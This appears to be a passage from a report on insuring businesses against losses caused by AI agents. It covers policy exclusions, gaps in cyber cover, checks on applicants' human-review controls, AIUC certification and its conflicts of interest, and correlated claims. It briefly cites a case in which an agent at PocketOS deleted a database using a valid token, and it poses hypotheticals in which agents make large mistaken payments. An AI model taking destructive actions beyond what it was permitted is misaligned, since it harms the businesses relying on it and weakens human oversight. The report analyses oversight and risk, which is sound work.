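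Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies instead. ISO, which writes standard wordings for American insurers, offers an optional form, CG 40 47, that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to S&P Global, which cites the Financial Times.

Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is much broader than ISO's form. Insure Your Agent describes it as removing professional liability cover for any claim that arises from the use, deployment or development of AI, including claims about poor AI governance. Having excellent reviewers would not give a company any more cover under that wording, but the company would still have a reason to keep them, since it would bear the whole loss itself.

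Cyber insurance may not fill the gap. Many cyber policies pay for losses from a security failure or unauthorised access, typically by a hacker. When an agent deletes a database with a working token, as at PocketOS, the deletion may not count as either. The company could argue that nobody authorised the agent to use the token that way. The insurer could reply that the token was valid and that the company let the agent reach it. Some policies also cover accidental system failures or staff mistakes, but that wording may not cover a decision made by software.

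Before renewal, a company can ask its insurer in writing whether the policy pays if the company's own AI agent mistakenly deletes data or sends money using a valid login, with no intruder involved. Chubb (2026) tells brokers that questions about AI are "becoming core renewal conversations".

### When an insurer can check

Insurers can use the application, tests before cover starts, policy conditions, and the investigation after a loss to find out whether human review works.

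The application is the cheapest source of evidence, but "Do you have human oversight of AI?" is a poor question because almost everyone can answer yes. A better application would ask how many payments above $10,000 the agent requested in the past 90 days, how many the reviewers refused, and how many planted errors they missed. A company that had never tested its reviewers with planted errors would have to disclose that.

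A company can lose its cover if it answers an underwriter's question incorrectly. Suppose a company pays $20,000 for a policy and states that a person approves every payment above $10,000. In fact, a manager has switched the approvals off at night, and the agent loses $300,000 at 2 a.m. In many US states, the insurer could try to cancel the policy from the start if the false answer was material to its decision to insure the company. If it succeeded, it would refund the premium, and the company would bear the whole loss.

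English law is more graduated. If the company's mistake was honest or careless, and the insurer would still have sold the policy but at a premium of $40,000, the insurer can pay the same share of the claim as the company paid of that premium. Here that is half, or $150,000. If the company lied, the insurer can refuse the claim and keep the premium. Whoever fills in the form should therefore check the live settings rather than copy the answer from a policy document.

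Testing an agent before cover starts gives the insurer its own evidence. AIUC and Armilla both do this, although their published descriptions focus on the AI rather than its human reviewers. Schellman describes an AIUC-1 process that takes about four to eight weeks, in which AIUC's team looks for gaps and then helps the company close them. This should make agents safer, but it means AIUC then tests a system it has helped to improve.

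Policy conditions can keep a control in place after the test. An insurer might require the company to keep human approval for large payments, repeat the tests every quarter, save the logs and report material changes. If nobody checks a condition until there is a claim, it may only give the insurer grounds to refuse payment. An automatic alert to the insurer and the company when someone turns approvals off would be more useful, because they could fix the problem before it caused a loss.

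After a loss, the insurer can compare the company's answers with the records. It needs to know what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and whether the reviewer could have stopped the action. Without records, the insurer may struggle to tell whether the reviewer was careless or the control was never switched on. The company should keep a copy of the logs where neither the agent nor anyone using its login can alter it.

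### Do insurers' losses keep them honest?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when rating agencies were paid by the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

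AIUC's founders reply that credit-rating agencies did not have to pay when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC would bear losses on certified agents directly. The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. According to TBPN Digest, traditional insurers back its policies, and AIUC has not said publicly how it splits losses with them.

Suppose a stricter test would prevent $1 million a year in claims but cost AIUC $150,000 a year in fees from companies that gave up on certification. If AIUC paid every claim, the stricter test would leave it $850,000 better off. If it paid only 10%, it would save $100,000 in claims and end up $50,000 worse off. The insurers that paid the other 90% would want the stricter test, so they have good reason to examine AIUC's methods rather than just accept its certificates.

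In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs the widely used SOC 2 security audits, joined AIUC in offering an AI assurance certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's involvement could give the certificate more authority, but AIUC still has a commercial interest in the result. AIUC acknowledged to the Financial Stability Board that it has an interest in the spread of outside assurance, and said that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement.

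Insurers have few past claims to help them price the risk accurately. If an insurer sold 50 one-year policies and received no claims, the true claim rate could still be as high as about 6% a year, at 95% confidence. As with seeded errors, showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 policy-years without a claim, and a new AI model could make that record out of date.

Large insurers also worry that many claims could arrive at once. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, contrasts their view with that of specialist insurers, who think that narrow policies and good governance can keep the risk within limits. Whether claims arrive together matters a great deal to an insurer's survival. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and will pay more than $20 million only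 about one year in 600. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but one year in 100 the insurer owes $1 billion.

Certification could add to this problem. If AIUC's tests leave out a type of failure, every certified agent may have the same weakness. AIUC warned the Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". Human reviewers may not help much if a shared model develops a fault, because it could fill every customer's review queue on the same day.

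No public data seem to link human review of AI agents to lower premiums or smaller insured losses. An insurer may offer a discount for review, but outsiders can't check whether claims experience justifies it. If review halved the yearly claim rate from 2% to 1%, insurers would need about 2,300 policy-years with review and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

No single insurer is likely to have that many comparable policies soon, so insurers would have to pool their records. AIUC has proposed that financial institutions classify AI incidents and near misses the same way, noting whether human oversight failed, how long detection took and which control limited the loss. If insurers also recorded how many planted errors each company's reviewers had caught before the incident, they could begin to test whether better reviewers lead to fewer claims.
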